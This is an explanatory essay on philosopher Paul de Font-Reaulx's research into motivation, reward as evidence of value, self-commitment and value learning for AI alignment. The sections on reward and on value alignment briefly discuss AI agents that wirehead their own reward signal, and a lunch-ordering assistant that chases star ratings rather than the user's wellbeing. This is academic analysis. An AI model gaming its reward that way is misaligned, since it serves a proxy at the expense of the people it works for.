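# Paul de Font-Reaulx on Rational Agency and AI Alignment

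## His work and the ideas it starts from

Paul de Font-Reaulx is a philosopher who works on motivation, decision theory and AI safety. He completed a BA in philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in 2017 and a BPhil, Oxford's two-year graduate degree in philosophy, in 2020. He then began a PhD at the University of Michigan, and spent part of it as a visitor at New York University. In his October 2025 CV, he expected to finish the PhD in 2026. Michigan's philosophy department has announced his dissertation defence, but it is unconfirmed whether the university has awarded the doctorate.

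He presented *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) at a symposium in May 2026, where he gave his affiliations as Michigan and Sophron Research. He and his co-authors use the Sophron name to release the data and code for their benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whoever is talking to them. It is otherwise unclear what kind of organisation Sophron is. He was already interested in AI before his doctorate. In 2018 he was a research intern at the Governance of AI Project, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and worked on a report about how authoritarian regimes might use AI. In 2025 he held a fellowship at the Future of Life Foundation, where he focused on testing how the most capable language models behave.

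Most of his papers concern how agents come to be motivated to do anything, and what follows from the answer for people and machines. His dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, starts from the observation that humans and animals have motivations, and that artificial agents perhaps do too. His central answer is a view he calls externalism about expected value maximization. On this view, a rational agent estimates how valuable an option is, much as it might estimate how heavy a box is, and its own desires do not settle the answer. The dissertation also has chapters on reward, pleasure, how experience changes desire, and why agents who maximize expected value would keep their commitments. The last chapter, written with Alejandro Botas and Luke Hewitt, measures sycophancy. He wrote the chapters on desire, reward and pleasure before the introduction, and they never mention externalism, though he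 thinks they fit it naturally.

He borrows his tools from outside philosophy. His University of Michigan profile describes his aim as building "computationally precise models of agency and evaluative cognition", where "evaluative cognition" means how minds judge things good or bad. According to his Mercatus Center biography, he also wants to use these models to draw moral conclusions about human autonomy and well-being. His dissertation committee also combined philosophy with other fields. Chandra Sripada, who holds a post in both psychiatry and philosophy, chaired it, and the other members were the decision theorist James Joyce, the moral philosopher Peter Railton, the psychologist Rick Lewis and the philosopher of mind David Chalmers.

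### Utility, reward and value

An office worker is deciding where to have lunch. She can buy her usual sandwich, which she knows she will quite like, or try a new noodle bar, which might be wonderful or dreadful. Decision theorists describe her choice with numbers called utilities. Say the sandwich has a utility of 6, wonderful noodles have 10 and dreadful noodles have 2, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that the noodles are wonderful. The expected utility of the noodle bar is each possible utility multiplied by its probability, all added up:

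0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8

That is more than 6, so an expected utility maximizer, which always picks the option with the highest such total, chooses the noodles.

On the standard view, a utility function records what the agent prefers, with higher numbers for whatever she ranks higher, and the numbers don't measure pleasure. If she could have any of the three lunches for certain, only the order would matter, and 100, 50 and 1 would do as well as 10, 6 and 2. Once she has to take risks, the gaps between the numbers matter too. Raising the sandwich from 6 to 8 would keep the lunches in the same order, but she would now prefer the sandwich to the gamble. Doubling every number would change none of her choices.

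So a utility function is a ranking with a little extra information about risk. It leaves out why she likes noodles and what else she would like if she likes them. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) says the wide use of such simple utility functions in AI research has obscured a structure in human values that a machine could exploit.

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person must maximize expected utility. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs hold that only expected utility maximizers are rational. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argues against them, defending people who weigh risk in a way that she thinks expected utility theory cannot capture. De Font-Reaulx stays close to the orthodox view. He accepts that rational agents maximize some measure of value, but disagrees about where that measure comes from.

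Expected utility theory takes the worker's numbers as given. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, deals with an agent that must learn by trial and error what is worth doing. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts what it does next. The reward covers only the present moment, but an ideal agent maximizes the total reward it expects over time, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call that expected total the value of a situation.

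The option with the higher immediate reward can have the lower value. Suppose our worker has found that the noodles reliably bring a reward of 10 at lunch but leave her drowsy all afternoon, a later reward of -5. The sandwich brings a reward of 6 and no drowsiness. The noodles have the higher reward at one o'clock, but the sandwich has the higher value over the whole day, 6 against 5. For an impatient worker who gives the afternoon only half its weight, the noodles have the higher value, 7.5 against 6.

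She does not need to do this arithmetic at the counter. One standard method, temporal-difference learning, updates an estimate of value a step at a time. In the simple form that de Font-Reaulx uses, it has two lines:

δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

V_new(s) = V_old(s) + δ

Here s is the situation the agent is in, s′ is the one that comes next, r is the reward on the way, and V is the agent's current estimate of value. The quantity δ is the surprise: how much better or worse things turned out than the agent expected. On her first visit the worker thinks of the noodles as a treat and no more, so V(s) is 10. She eats them, and r is 10 as she expected. But she has now landed in a drowsy afternoon, which she knows from experience to be worth −5. The surprise is 10 − 5 − 10, or −5, and her estimate of a noodle lunch falls from 10 to 5. (Working versions of the method also apply the discount, and they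 move the estimate only part of the way each time.)

De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. The cheese has a reward of 1 and the mouse expected nothing, so δ is 1 and the value of the sound goes up. The sound now predicts something good, though the sound itself is no use to a hungry mouse.

The method is of interest outside engineering because brains use it too. De Font-Reaulx cites a 1997 paper by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague for the finding that the activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, encodes the same surprise term. Results like this have led some philosophers to rebuild their theories of motivation around reinforcement learning. A contributor to the Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* proposes replacing the everyday notion of desire with reward and value.

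Much of de Font-Reaulx's work on motivation concerns a problem with that proposal. The contributor defines reward as the "intrinsic desirability" of a stimulus. In a computer program, however, the reward is a number that the designer chose to send. The program learns from this number and is also supposed to maximize it. Nobody chose a reward function for human beings, so it is an open question what, if anything, plays both roles in us.

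The same vocabulary can describe the problem of value alignment, which is how to get an AI system to aim at what people actually value. Suppose the worker lets an AI assistant order her lunch. If its designers train it on the star rating she gives after the first bite, it will work as designed and learn to order noodles every day, because she rates the meal before she gets drowsy. In value learning, the machine instead infers what she cares about from what she orders. This helps it choose her lunch, but it is much less help in working out whether she would want to know that the noodle bar underpays its cooks, since nothing she has ever ordered bears on that. De Font-Reaulx's work on value learning starts from this gap between what people care about and what can be inferred from their behaviour.

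### Why AI worries him

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has published de Font-Reaulx's explanation of why he cares about existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He wrote that he had long believed the alignment problem would pose an existential risk if anyone developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities or better. He had doubted that AGI was likely enough to deserve much attention, but had recently come to think that it might arrive soon.

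He gave two reasons. One was progress in large language models. The other, which he called more significant, was a surprising overlap he had found in his own research between the computational models that explain human cognition and the models engineers use to design artificial agents. This made him think that "we are approximating general principles of intelligence".

The statement is undated but probably comes from around 2022 or 2023, because the research it describes, modelling the structure of human values with reinforcement learning, closely matches what he was doing then. His June 2025 CV lists a 2022 talk called "Is Reward Enough for Humans?" and, for 2023, a talk on reinforcement learning as a model of human evaluation and a project called "Alignment and the Structure of Human Values" (de Font-Reaulx, 2025). The statement is best read as his view at that time.

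In his argument from overlap, he does not say which models he means, though reinforcement learning is the likely candidate and the dopamine finding is the best-known case. If brains and artificial agents learn by the same rule, that is some evidence that the rule is a good general solution rather than just an engineering trick. But part of the resemblance is there by design, since computer scientists developed temporal-difference learning with animal conditioning in mind. The rule also covers only how estimates of value change, which leaves out much of what people mean by intelligence. Even a perfect match would bear mainly on whether AGI is possible. His lesser reason, the progress in language models, seems to be stronger evidence about how soon it might come.

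De Font-Reaulx wanted his research to describe the structure of human values well enough for an AGI to predict people's preferences, even when they had not stated them or had stated them wrongly. He believed this modelling, if it worked, could solve a significant part of the alignment problem.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as paul_dfr, he has also commented on the dispute between people who worry about AI safety and those who find the worry speculative. He wrote that many critics still thought the field rested largely on thought experiments only loosely tied to current technology. He had "something between a belief and a hope" that the dispute would settle down as experiments showed how difficult it is to train models towards intended goals, such as avoiding sycophancy.

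### What he has published

Some of de Font-Reaulx's papers have had much more outside scrutiny than others. Unless another date is given, each paper's status below is the one he reported in October 2025.

| Work | Status |
|---|---|
| "What Makes Discrimination Wrong?" | Published in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, 2017 |
| "Do Expected Utility Maximizers Have Commitment Issues?" | Peer-reviewed, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* |
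| "Motivation, Pleasure, and Valence", with Chandra Sripada | Invited, forthcoming in *Philosophia* |
| "DeliberationBench", with Luke Hewitt and Max Kroner Dale | Published in conference proceedings, July 2026 |
| "Alignment as a Dynamic Process" | Workshop paper, 2022 |
| "Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values" | Workshop paper, 2023; online since May 2025 |
| "Generative Theory of Mind and the Value Misgeneralization Problem" | Non-archival paper, 2023 |
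| "MoReBench", on moral reasoning in language models, with 17 co-authors | Preprint, under review |
| "What Stands to Desire as Perception Stands to Belief?" | Draft and dissertation chapter |
| "A Conflation of Valences" | Draft and dissertation chapter |
| "Reward is Evidence of Value" | Dissertation chapter |
| "Rationality Externalized" | Introductory essay of the dissertation |
| "The AI Epistemic Deference Index", with Alejandro Botas and Luke Hewitt | Dissertation chapter; revised preprint, August 2026 |
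| "Epistemic Virtues for Large Language Model Evaluations" | In progress, title only |
| "Self-Reflective Artificial Superintelligence" | In progress, title only |

Of his work on rational agency, the paper on commitment is the furthest along toward publication. The journal had asked him for minor revisions by June 2025, and by October he listed the paper as forthcoming. *DeliberationBench*, which tests whether language models shift people's political opinions in a desirable direction, was still under review that October. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) have since published it in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

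He wrote both of his workshop papers on alignment for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. He presented the 2022 paper as an online poster but did not give the talk planned for the 2023 one. NeurIPS workshops usually review papers more lightly than the main conference does, and he lists both papers as non-archival, so they do not count as formal publications. Externalism, the dissertation's central view, has had even less exposure. He set it out under that name in an essay written for the dissertation, and the defence announcement invited anyone who wanted to read the full text beforehand to ask him for a draft.

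## What a rational agent pursues, and why it keeps its commitments

Economists and decision theorists usually start from what an agent wants. On this view, if the office worker prefers noodles to a sandwich, noodles are the better lunch for her. She can misjudge the odds that the noodles are good, or choose against her own ranking, but the ranking itself can't be wrong, because there is no further fact about the value of noodles.

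De Font-Reaulx drops this assumption. Under externalism a rational agent still picks the option with the highest expected value, but she represents value, like weight, as a quantity that exists independently of her. She can therefore be wrong about an option's value, just as she can be wrong about a suitcase's weight. Unlike estimates of weight, though, estimates of value directly govern behaviour. He writes that "motivation is the direct pursuit of expected value".

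The externalist view keeps the arithmetic of the lunch example but interprets the numbers differently. On the usual view, the 10 for wonderful noodles measures how strongly she prefers them, while on the externalist view it is her estimate of what they are worth, so she can be unsure of it. Suppose she comes to think that wonderful noodles are equally likely to be worth 6 or 10. Her estimate drops to 8, and the expected value of the noodle bar becomes 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6, less than the sandwich's 6. Before lunch, she has reason to find out how much wonderful noodles are really worth, as well as how good the cook is.

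Other philosophers have defended parts of this picture. Haas argues that the mind represents facts as better or worse, as well as representing what they are. In *Evaluative Cognition*, Pollock studied how people and artificial agents assess value, and set aside the question of what value is. Externalism goes further by treating these assessments as estimates of something the agent does not determine.

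"Rationality Externalized", the essay that introduces the view, and the three papers that add detail to it are not publicly available in full. The dissertation abstract is the main source for all four, and de Font-Reaulx's May 2026 talk adds a good deal about reward.

### How experience changes desire

When the worker sees rain, she comes to believe that it is raining because perception updates her belief, not because she decides to believe it. When she tries the noodles, she comes to want them more, but it is less obvious what updates her desire. De Font-Reaulx proposes a mental capacity that does this, which he calls conaception. It provides signals that update her representation of how valuable noodles are, and her desire changes with that representation. He defines conaception by its function, which leaves open what in the brain performs it. He also suggests that evolution has tuned our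 minds to interpret these signals in a way that steers us towards what is really good for us.

Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie had already compared desire with perception. Both hold, roughly, that to want something is for it to seem good, much as a stick in water seems bent. De Font-Reaulx instead compares desire with belief, and in his account a separate capacity corresponds to perception.

The two accounts differ on how desires should respond to better information. If desire is like perception, it should often persist, just as a stick in water still looks bent to people who know it is straight. If desire is like belief, it should give way, as the belief that the stick is bent does. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of wanting a donut, reading "600 calories" on the label, and wanting it less. But plenty of people read the label and want the donut just as much. He could reply that the signal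 persists while their estimate of the donut's value falls. He would then have to explain why they still eat it, since on his view the estimate governs what they do.

### Reward as evidence of value

In standard reinforcement learning, reward is both the signal an agent learns from and the thing it maximizes. In his talk, de Font-Reaulx argued that nothing in humans plays both roles, and that the two candidates proposed so far each fail to play one of them.

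Nativists identify reward with inborn signals that things like calorie-rich food, sex and injury set off. Such signals are simple enough to learn from, but they are a poor candidate for what people ultimately seek. If people sought only the signals, science and love would be roundabout ways of triggering them, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggers them directly. Yet we treat compulsive doomscrolling as a problem, and can sometimes resist it on reflection. The rival proposal identifies reward with reaching the goals a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing her children flourish. These are much better candidates, but she presumably had to learn them, and learning already requires something to aim at.

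His solution, evidentialism about reward, is that the mind tries to maximize a hidden quantity he calls basic value, and reward signals are evidence about it. A reward signal changes our estimate of how good something is, just as light on the retina changes our estimate of how far away a tree is. In both cases, the signal is distinct from the thing we are estimating.

The formal version has a hidden parameter θ, which fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of getting from situation s to situation s′ by action a. The agent cannot observe the true setting, θ*. It receives an observation o, such as a reward signal, that is more likely under some settings than others, and it revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

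new belief in θ ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × old belief in θ

Its estimate of value is the average over all the settings, weighted by how strongly it believes in each.

In an invented example, suppose the worker thinks the noodles have a basic value of either 8 or 4, with equal odds, so her estimate is 6. A strong reward signal has a probability of 80% if the value is 8 and 30% if it is 4. After one strong signal, her confidence in 8 rises to 73% and her estimate to 6.9. After a second, they rise to 88% and 7.5.

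Now suppose she knows that an electrode in her brain will produce a strong signal whatever she eats. The signal is then equally likely on both hypotheses, so her estimate stays at 6. This is how evidentialism deals with wireheading, in which an agent stimulates its own reward signal and neglects whatever the signal normally tracks. De Font-Reaulx compares a manufactured reward to an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know where it comes from. He applies this to AI safety, arguing that a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead, because it would be deliberately producing misleading evidence about its own target.

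Few animals can be running Bayes' rule over hypotheses about value, and his convergence result is meant to show that they don't need to. Bayesian learners settle on the true θ* if it fits their model of the world and their evidence is not systematically misleading. He then takes the ordinary temporal-difference rule and feeds it the same signal in place of r. If the signal is unbiased, meaning that at each step it is right on average,

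E[o | s, a, s′, θ*] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

then the simple rule reaches the same values as the Bayesian. (The proof, which builds on a 1992 result by Peter Dayan, covers agents that store a separate estimate for every situation.) A mouse could therefore end up with a Bayesian's values just by adding up its surprises.

De Font-Reaulx shows why this condition matters with the case of an agent whose real target is healthy eating but whose signal tracks sugar. However much it eats, it will never converge on the right values. A simple temporal-difference learner also has no defence against the electrode, because it learns from each reward without modelling where the reward came from. So only agents that understand how their rewards arise resist wireheading. An AI system trained in the ordinary way would not automatically have this resistance.

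### What there is to estimate

The sugar case shows that a reward can be wrong if there is something for it to be wrong about. De Font-Reaulx says his account doesn't require value realism, the view that some things are valuable regardless of what anyone thinks of them. He defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that motivates an agent in proportion to its size. In his example, Kurt tries to maximize holiness. We can fully explain what Kurt does even if nothing is holy. Whether anything makes his estimates of holiness accurate is a separate question.

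The example of Kurt is a good answer to the charge that the psychology depends on realism, but it raises a problem for the convergence result. If there is no holiness, there is no true θ* for Kurt's estimates to approach, and his reward signals are neither accurate nor misleading. Without some standard of correctness, de Font-Reaulx would also lose the contrast between healthy eating and sugar. If the standard were what the worker would want after careful reflection, her rewards could still be wrong, but value would again depend on her desires, though indirectly. A more promising standard is what is good for her given the kind of creature she is. Noodles can be good for her and bad for a colleague with a wheat allergy, whatever either of them wants. De Font-Reaulx's remark about evolution suggests this standard, but evolution selects for reproduction, and our taste for sugar shows that what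 evolution favors can be far from what is good for us.

Chandra Sripada, de Font-Reaulx's supervisor, raised a related challenge in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*. The programme of UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* lists him as speaking the day after de Font-Reaulx. Sripada argued that a learner cannot learn its own reward function, because something has to define success before learning can start. In animals, biology defines it. If an agent's reward function ranks cheese above grapes, the agent can pick grapes by accident or through ignorance, but it cannot knowingly and competently prefer them. He concluded that such agents are not truly responsible for what they do, and that neither are we if humans are built this way.

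He also considered a reply that sounds close to evidentialism. Bayesians with different starting beliefs converge on the truth given enough evidence, so perhaps agents with different starting rewards could converge on the right aims. Sripada answered that this comparison wrongly matches rewards with beliefs. A Bayesian's beliefs correspond to an agent's estimates of value, which change with learning. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy for judging those beliefs, which stays fixed.

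De Font-Reaulx can agree with most of this, since in his model the target never changes either. His cheese-lover could still discover that cheese is overrated, if its cheese signals turned out to be misleading. But it would first need some prior idea of which signals indicate value, the P(o | s, a, s′, θ) in the formula. If two animals had the same experiences, but one was built to treat sweetness as a sign of value and the other as a sign of the opposite, they would never agree, even if each learned flawlessly. We can settle this kind of dispute about a suitcase's weight by putting it on a scale, but nobody has an equivalent for value. This seems the weakest point in the comparison with weight.

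Externalism also changes de Font-Reaulx's view of ends and means. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, he gave some outcomes intrinsic value and derived the value of others from them. By the 2026 talk, he held that nothing has terminal or instrumental value "full stop", because every motivation aims at tracking expected basic value.

### Pleasure and the reward signal

In "A Conflation of Valences", de Font-Reaulx argues that identifying reward signals with hedonic valence, or how good or bad something feels, is empirically implausible. On the view he rejects, the pleasure of eating the noodles is itself the signal that trains the worker to come back. The abstract doesn't give his evidence, but other researchers have found some that points the same way. Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach, who study pleasure in the brain, distinguish "liking" from "wanting". Stimulating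 certain spots in a rat's brain makes it lick its lips more over its food without eating more, and stimulating others makes it eat more without seeming to enjoy it more. These findings separate pleasure from the urge to eat, but they don't directly separate it from the signal that drives learning. Parr (2026) provides more direct evidence in *Affect, Learning, and Choice*. His experiments on people's feelings during conditioning gave initial evidence that how good or bad something feels follows the value of the thing itself, measured against some point of comparison, and not its effect on learning.

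If Parr is right, pleasure belongs more with the estimate of value than with the evidence for it. The philosopher Peter Carruthers (2025), in *Pleasure and Desire*, says that pleasure and displeasure play a part in nearly all decision making, and that the standard model of explaining actions by beliefs and desires misses this. He could accept Parr's view and keep that claim, but give up the idea that pleasure is the learning signal. De Font-Reaulx and Sripada wrote "Motivation, Pleasure, and Valence" for a symposium on Carruthers's book *Explaining Our Actions*, which *Pleasure and Desire* summarises. Their paper isn't publicly available, so it is unclear how far they disagree with him.

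The separation matters for deciding which beings are sentient, meaning capable of conscious experiences that feel good or bad (Butlin, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*). If reward were pleasure, then finding reward learning in a snail or a computer program would be strong evidence that it feels something. Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, concludes that if learning requires feeling, the training of modern AI systems is already producing experience on a large scale. De Font-Reaulx says that his separation has implications for the distribution of sentience, but his abstract doesn't spell them out. The natural implication is that reward learning by itself would be weak evidence of feeling, in animals as well as in machines. The separation would not show that either lacks feeling, since they might have it for other reasons. In his October 2025 CV, de Font-Reaulx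 listed an upcoming talk in Berkeley called "Does Reinforcement Provide Evidence about Sentience?" and a grant of $23,900 to free up a semester for work on AI sentience.

### Why keep a commitment?

Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and knows that their song will make him want to steer onto the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Under expected utility theory, a rational agent chooses by the preferences it has at the time. Once the song has changed what Ulysses wants, steering for the rocks is the rational choice, so he can protect himself only by making it impossible beforehand.

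Critics say that this advice is absurd in ordinary life. Suppose that on Monday the office worker plans to study on Friday evening. She values studying at 8 and an evening of drinks at 2. (The numbers here and below are illustrative, not from de Font-Reaulx's paper.) She foresees an invitation and knows that by Friday she will value drinks at 5 and studying at 3, so she expects to go out. The advice implies that on Monday she should be willing to give up anything worth less than 6 to her to have someone lock her in with her books. Most of us would think she should just stick to her plan.

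Dean (2022), in *Temptation and Self Control*, says there is arguably not much evidence of demand for commitment outside the laboratory, beyond informal devices like New Year's resolutions and joining a gym. This is weak support for the critics, because the theory predicts such demand only from people who foresee their own temptations and are certain about the future, and many of us lack that foresight and certainty.

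In "Do Expected Utility Maximizers Have Commitment Issues?", de Font-Reaulx replies that these agents typically have a reason to keep their commitments after all. He borrows from Bayesian reputation games, in which one player doesn't know what type of person the other is and learns from how they behave. A shopkeeper who could cheat a customer today may stay honest to keep the customer's trust. Here the worker is both shopkeeper and customer. The full text isn't public, so the following is a reconstruction of the argument from the abstract:

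1. Many of her plans pay off only if she follows through later.
2. She is unsure whether she will, and judges partly from her own record.
3. A plan worth starting if she will probably finish it may not be worth starting otherwise.
4. Keeping a commitment therefore makes better plans rational for her in future, and breaking it can rule them out.
5. When temptation comes, she still cares about what those plans would bring her.

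Her future plans therefore belong in Friday night's calculation. Suppose that next month she could take a course that costs 6 and is worth 10 if she finishes it and nothing otherwise. She thinks she is equally likely to be steady, and always follow through, or fickle, and follow through 20% of the time. Overall, that gives her a 60% chance of finishing, so she would expect to break exactly even.

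If she goes out on Friday, she learns that she is fickle. Her chance of finishing drops to 20%, the course isn't worth the fee, and her total is the 5 from the drinks. If she stays in, her confidence that she is steady rises to 83% and her chance of finishing rises to about 87%. The course is then worth 0.867 × 10 − 6, or about 2.7, and her total is 3 + 2.7 = 5.7. Staying in is therefore better even by her Friday preferences, so she doesn't need anyone to lock the door.

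The basic idea predates de Font-Reaulx. *resolutions and rational bootstrapping* (2009), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, argues that breaking a promise to yourself costs you self-trust, so you will need an external constraint the next time you face temptation. In *“Eyes open” self-control*, Ainslie describes how people who predict their own behaviour can form self-enforcing contracts with their later selves. De Font-Reaulx adds the game-theoretic model and, in an appendix to the dissertation, a proof of his main result.

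One difficulty is that the worker knows she stayed in because of a calculation, whereas a customer sees only that the shopkeeper was honest. If a fickle person would have made the same calculation and also stayed in, she learns nothing about which type she is. Her chance of finishing the course is still 60%, so the course still only breaks even and she no longer has a reason to stay in. She does have a reason if she starts out more confident. If she is already 80% sure that she is steady, the course is worth 2.4 to her before Friday, and she would lose that by going out. Staying in is then worth 5.4, compared with 5 for going out. The argument therefore looks stronger for people who already trust themselves than for those who are trying to build that trust from nothing.

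### Where the argument runs out

Without the course or any other plan that her record could affect, the worker compares 3 with 5 and goes out. The critics' result therefore holds for a true one-off temptation, and on Monday she should still pay for the lock. But this matters less than it might seem, because few temptations are one-off in the relevant sense. Even if she never gets this invitation again, how she deals with it is evidence about how she will deal with others. Ulysses is a better example of a real one-off, since he would not survive to benefit from his reputation, and having himself tied to the mast seems right for him.

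The self-reputation argument has more difficulty when she knows which occasion is the last. Suppose she has ten Fridays of study before an exam, and nothing afterwards depends on her record. On the tenth, she has no reputation left to protect, so she goes out. She can foresee this on the ninth, so she has no reason to stay in then either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. In the early 1980s, the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a little uncertainty about a player's type can block this backward reasoning. If there is some chance that she is steady by nature, her record is worth protecting in the early weeks, and she becomes more likely to give in as the end approaches. The self-reputation argument can therefore explain why she studies in the first week, but it gives her no reason to keep a promise to herself on her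 deathbed.

The argument is weakest when her later self no longer cares about the earlier plans. In the first version of the example, the worker stays in on Friday only if she gives the course at least three quarters of the weight that the calculation assumed. If she has lost all interest in it, she goes out. She might have new plans that also require self-trust, such as training for a marathon, but giving up a subject she no longer cares about is little evidence of whether she would give up running. Edward McClennen's theory of "resolute choice" has a similar limit. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen thinks a later self has an incentive to honour an earlier resolution when doing so is the best outcome for the person's selves taken together. A self with entirely new aims may have no stake in that outcome. The critics' objection was about changes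 of preference, and de Font-Reaulx's reply helps less when the change is more thorough.

His abstract does not apply the commitment result to AI. One might infer that an AI agent could have this reason to keep its commitments if it has a lasting memory of its own conduct, but not if it starts every task afresh.

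## Predicting human values and guiding an AI's changing aims

The office worker in the earlier examples had to work out what noodles are worth to her. An AI that serves her has to work out the same thing, mostly by watching what she does. In the best-known method, inverse reinforcement learning, the AI looks for a reward function that would explain her behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns reward. The AI can then maximize the function it finds on her behalf.

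People make mistakes, so a usable version has to allow for some bad choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common way to do this, called Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person picks option c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If the sandwich has an expected utility of 6 and the noodle bar 6.8, a worker with a β of 0 picks at random. With a β of 1 she picks the noodles 69% of the time, and with a β of 5 she picks them 98% of the time.

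Even so, many different values can produce the same behaviour, which is known as the underdetermination problem. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, a shopper called Ben takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna.

Bayesian theory of mind, which Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum turned into a computational model, makes some progress by including what the AI already knows about a person's beliefs and values. Suppose Ben has complained about anchovies before, so the AI assigns only a 5% chance to his wanting them. Suppose also that someone who wants anchovies takes the anchovy can 90% of the time, and someone who wants tuna takes it by mistake 10% of the time. With these invented numbers, after watching Ben take the can, the AI should assign a 32% chance to his wanting anchovies, so a mistake is still more likely.

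This works only if the AI starts with sensible assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations isn't enough, because it cannot even rule out that people systematically choose what they least want.

### Values that nobody has shown

Even if the AI interprets everything Ben does correctly, it has no evidence of how he values outcomes he has never had a chance to act on. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one, so nothing in his behaviour shows this. He calls the task of predicting such attitudes the value generalization problem. Watching Ben shop for another year would not help, because the AI would still see no behaviour that bears on scorpions. This differs from the anchovy case, where the AI has seen the relevant behaviour but has too many explanations for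 it.

In his notation, V is the person's value function, which gives a number to every outcome she cares about, and V′ is the AI's copy of it. V covers how she would judge an outcome if she encountered it, so she can value things she has never thought about. Her behaviour reveals her values for only some outcomes, so V′ can match V perfectly on those and be wrong everywhere else. Such errors hardly matter for a program that picks the next song, but they matter a great deal for an AI that could cause or prevent new kinds of catastrophe.

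Many AI safety researchers have assumed that human values are too messy to predict. De Font-Reaulx's examples of human values include fast cars, burgers, free speech, Liverpool scoring and the survival of the tiger, and no single principle, such as pleasure, seems to cover them all. He grants that statistics can predict some values, as when Spotify predicts whether someone will like a band she has never heard. But he expects such methods to be unreliable where values depend heavily on personal circumstances, and inadequate where there are no earlier cases to learn from.

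### Inferring values from other values

His solution starts from how easily people can predict what a stranger wants. For example, he doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. The cousin presumably values health and bodily integrity, and a scorpion threatens both.

People value many things as means to other things they value. De Font-Reaulx's main example is Miriam, who values not having the flu and believes a vaccine will help. An AI that knows this can infer that she values being vaccinated and will probably get the shot. Conversely, if it sees her get the shot, it can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from there that she values not having the flu. Bayesian theory of mind already explains actions by the values they serve, and de Font-Reaulx extends it to explain values by the more basic values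 they serve.

The distinction between means and ends is old. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume on a man who exercises to stay healthy, wants health because sickness is painful, and can give no further reason for hating pain. In 1973, the psychologist Milton Rokeach distinguished terminal from instrumental values. Shalom Schwartz's framework is the most widely used today, according to *VALUEFLOW* (2026). It arranges ten broad values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. The circle can help an AI guess that someone who prizes status will put less weight on helping strangers, but it doesn't explain why Miriam wants a flu shot.

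De Font-Reaulx thinks AI researchers have neglected this structure because of how they represent values. He has two complaints about standard inverse reinforcement learning. First, it describes people with utility functions, which can represent that Miriam values being vaccinated and values being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. Second, it confuses reward with value. An AI that sees Miriam choose the vaccine may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and would then book her in even if this year's vaccine turned out not to work.

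These complaints apply to some versions of the method more than others. An inverse reinforcement learner with a model of how vaccines affect flu can consider the hypothesis that Miriam cares only about the flu, and derive her interest in the vaccine from that. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning has the tools for this, namely world models, and he proposes building them into value learning.

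### A formula for the value of an outcome

In an appendix, he suggests how to compute these values. If an outcome o affects other outcomes x₁ to xₙ, its value is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of o, meaning what it is worth apart from its effects. Impact is the difference that o makes through x:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

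The sign ¬ means "not", and the probabilities are the person's own. The first bracket is what she expects from x if o happens, and the second is what she expects if it doesn't.

Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She puts her risk at 2% with the vaccine and 10% without it. The Impact of the vaccine is then −2 − (−10) = 8. It also gives her a sore arm, worth −2, so being vaccinated has a value of 6. For a friend whose existing immunity keeps her risk at 2% either way, the Impact is 0 and the value of vaccination is −2, so she should skip it.

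The probabilities have to reflect causes. Suppose most of the vaccinated people Miriam knows are nurses, who meet more flu patients. Learning that someone is vaccinated might then raise the odds that this person gets the flu, even though the vaccine lowers them. De Font-Reaulx therefore recommends Judea Pearl's do-operator, which gives the probability of x if someone intervened to bring o about, without changing beliefs about what usually causes o.

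The formula resembles the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as its reward plus the expected value of what follows. For both Miriam and her immune friend, the Bellman value of being vaccinated is a total of −2 − 2 = −4, because both get a sore arm and run a 2% risk of flu. Impact is this total minus what each could expect without the vaccine, which is −10 for Miriam and −2 for her friend. The vaccine's impact is therefore 6 for Miriam and −2 for her friend. An agent using the Bellman equation would make the same choices, since it would compare the two states before acting. De Font-Reaulx's formula has the advantage of isolating what the vaccine contributes, which is closer to what people mean when they say they value being vaccinated.

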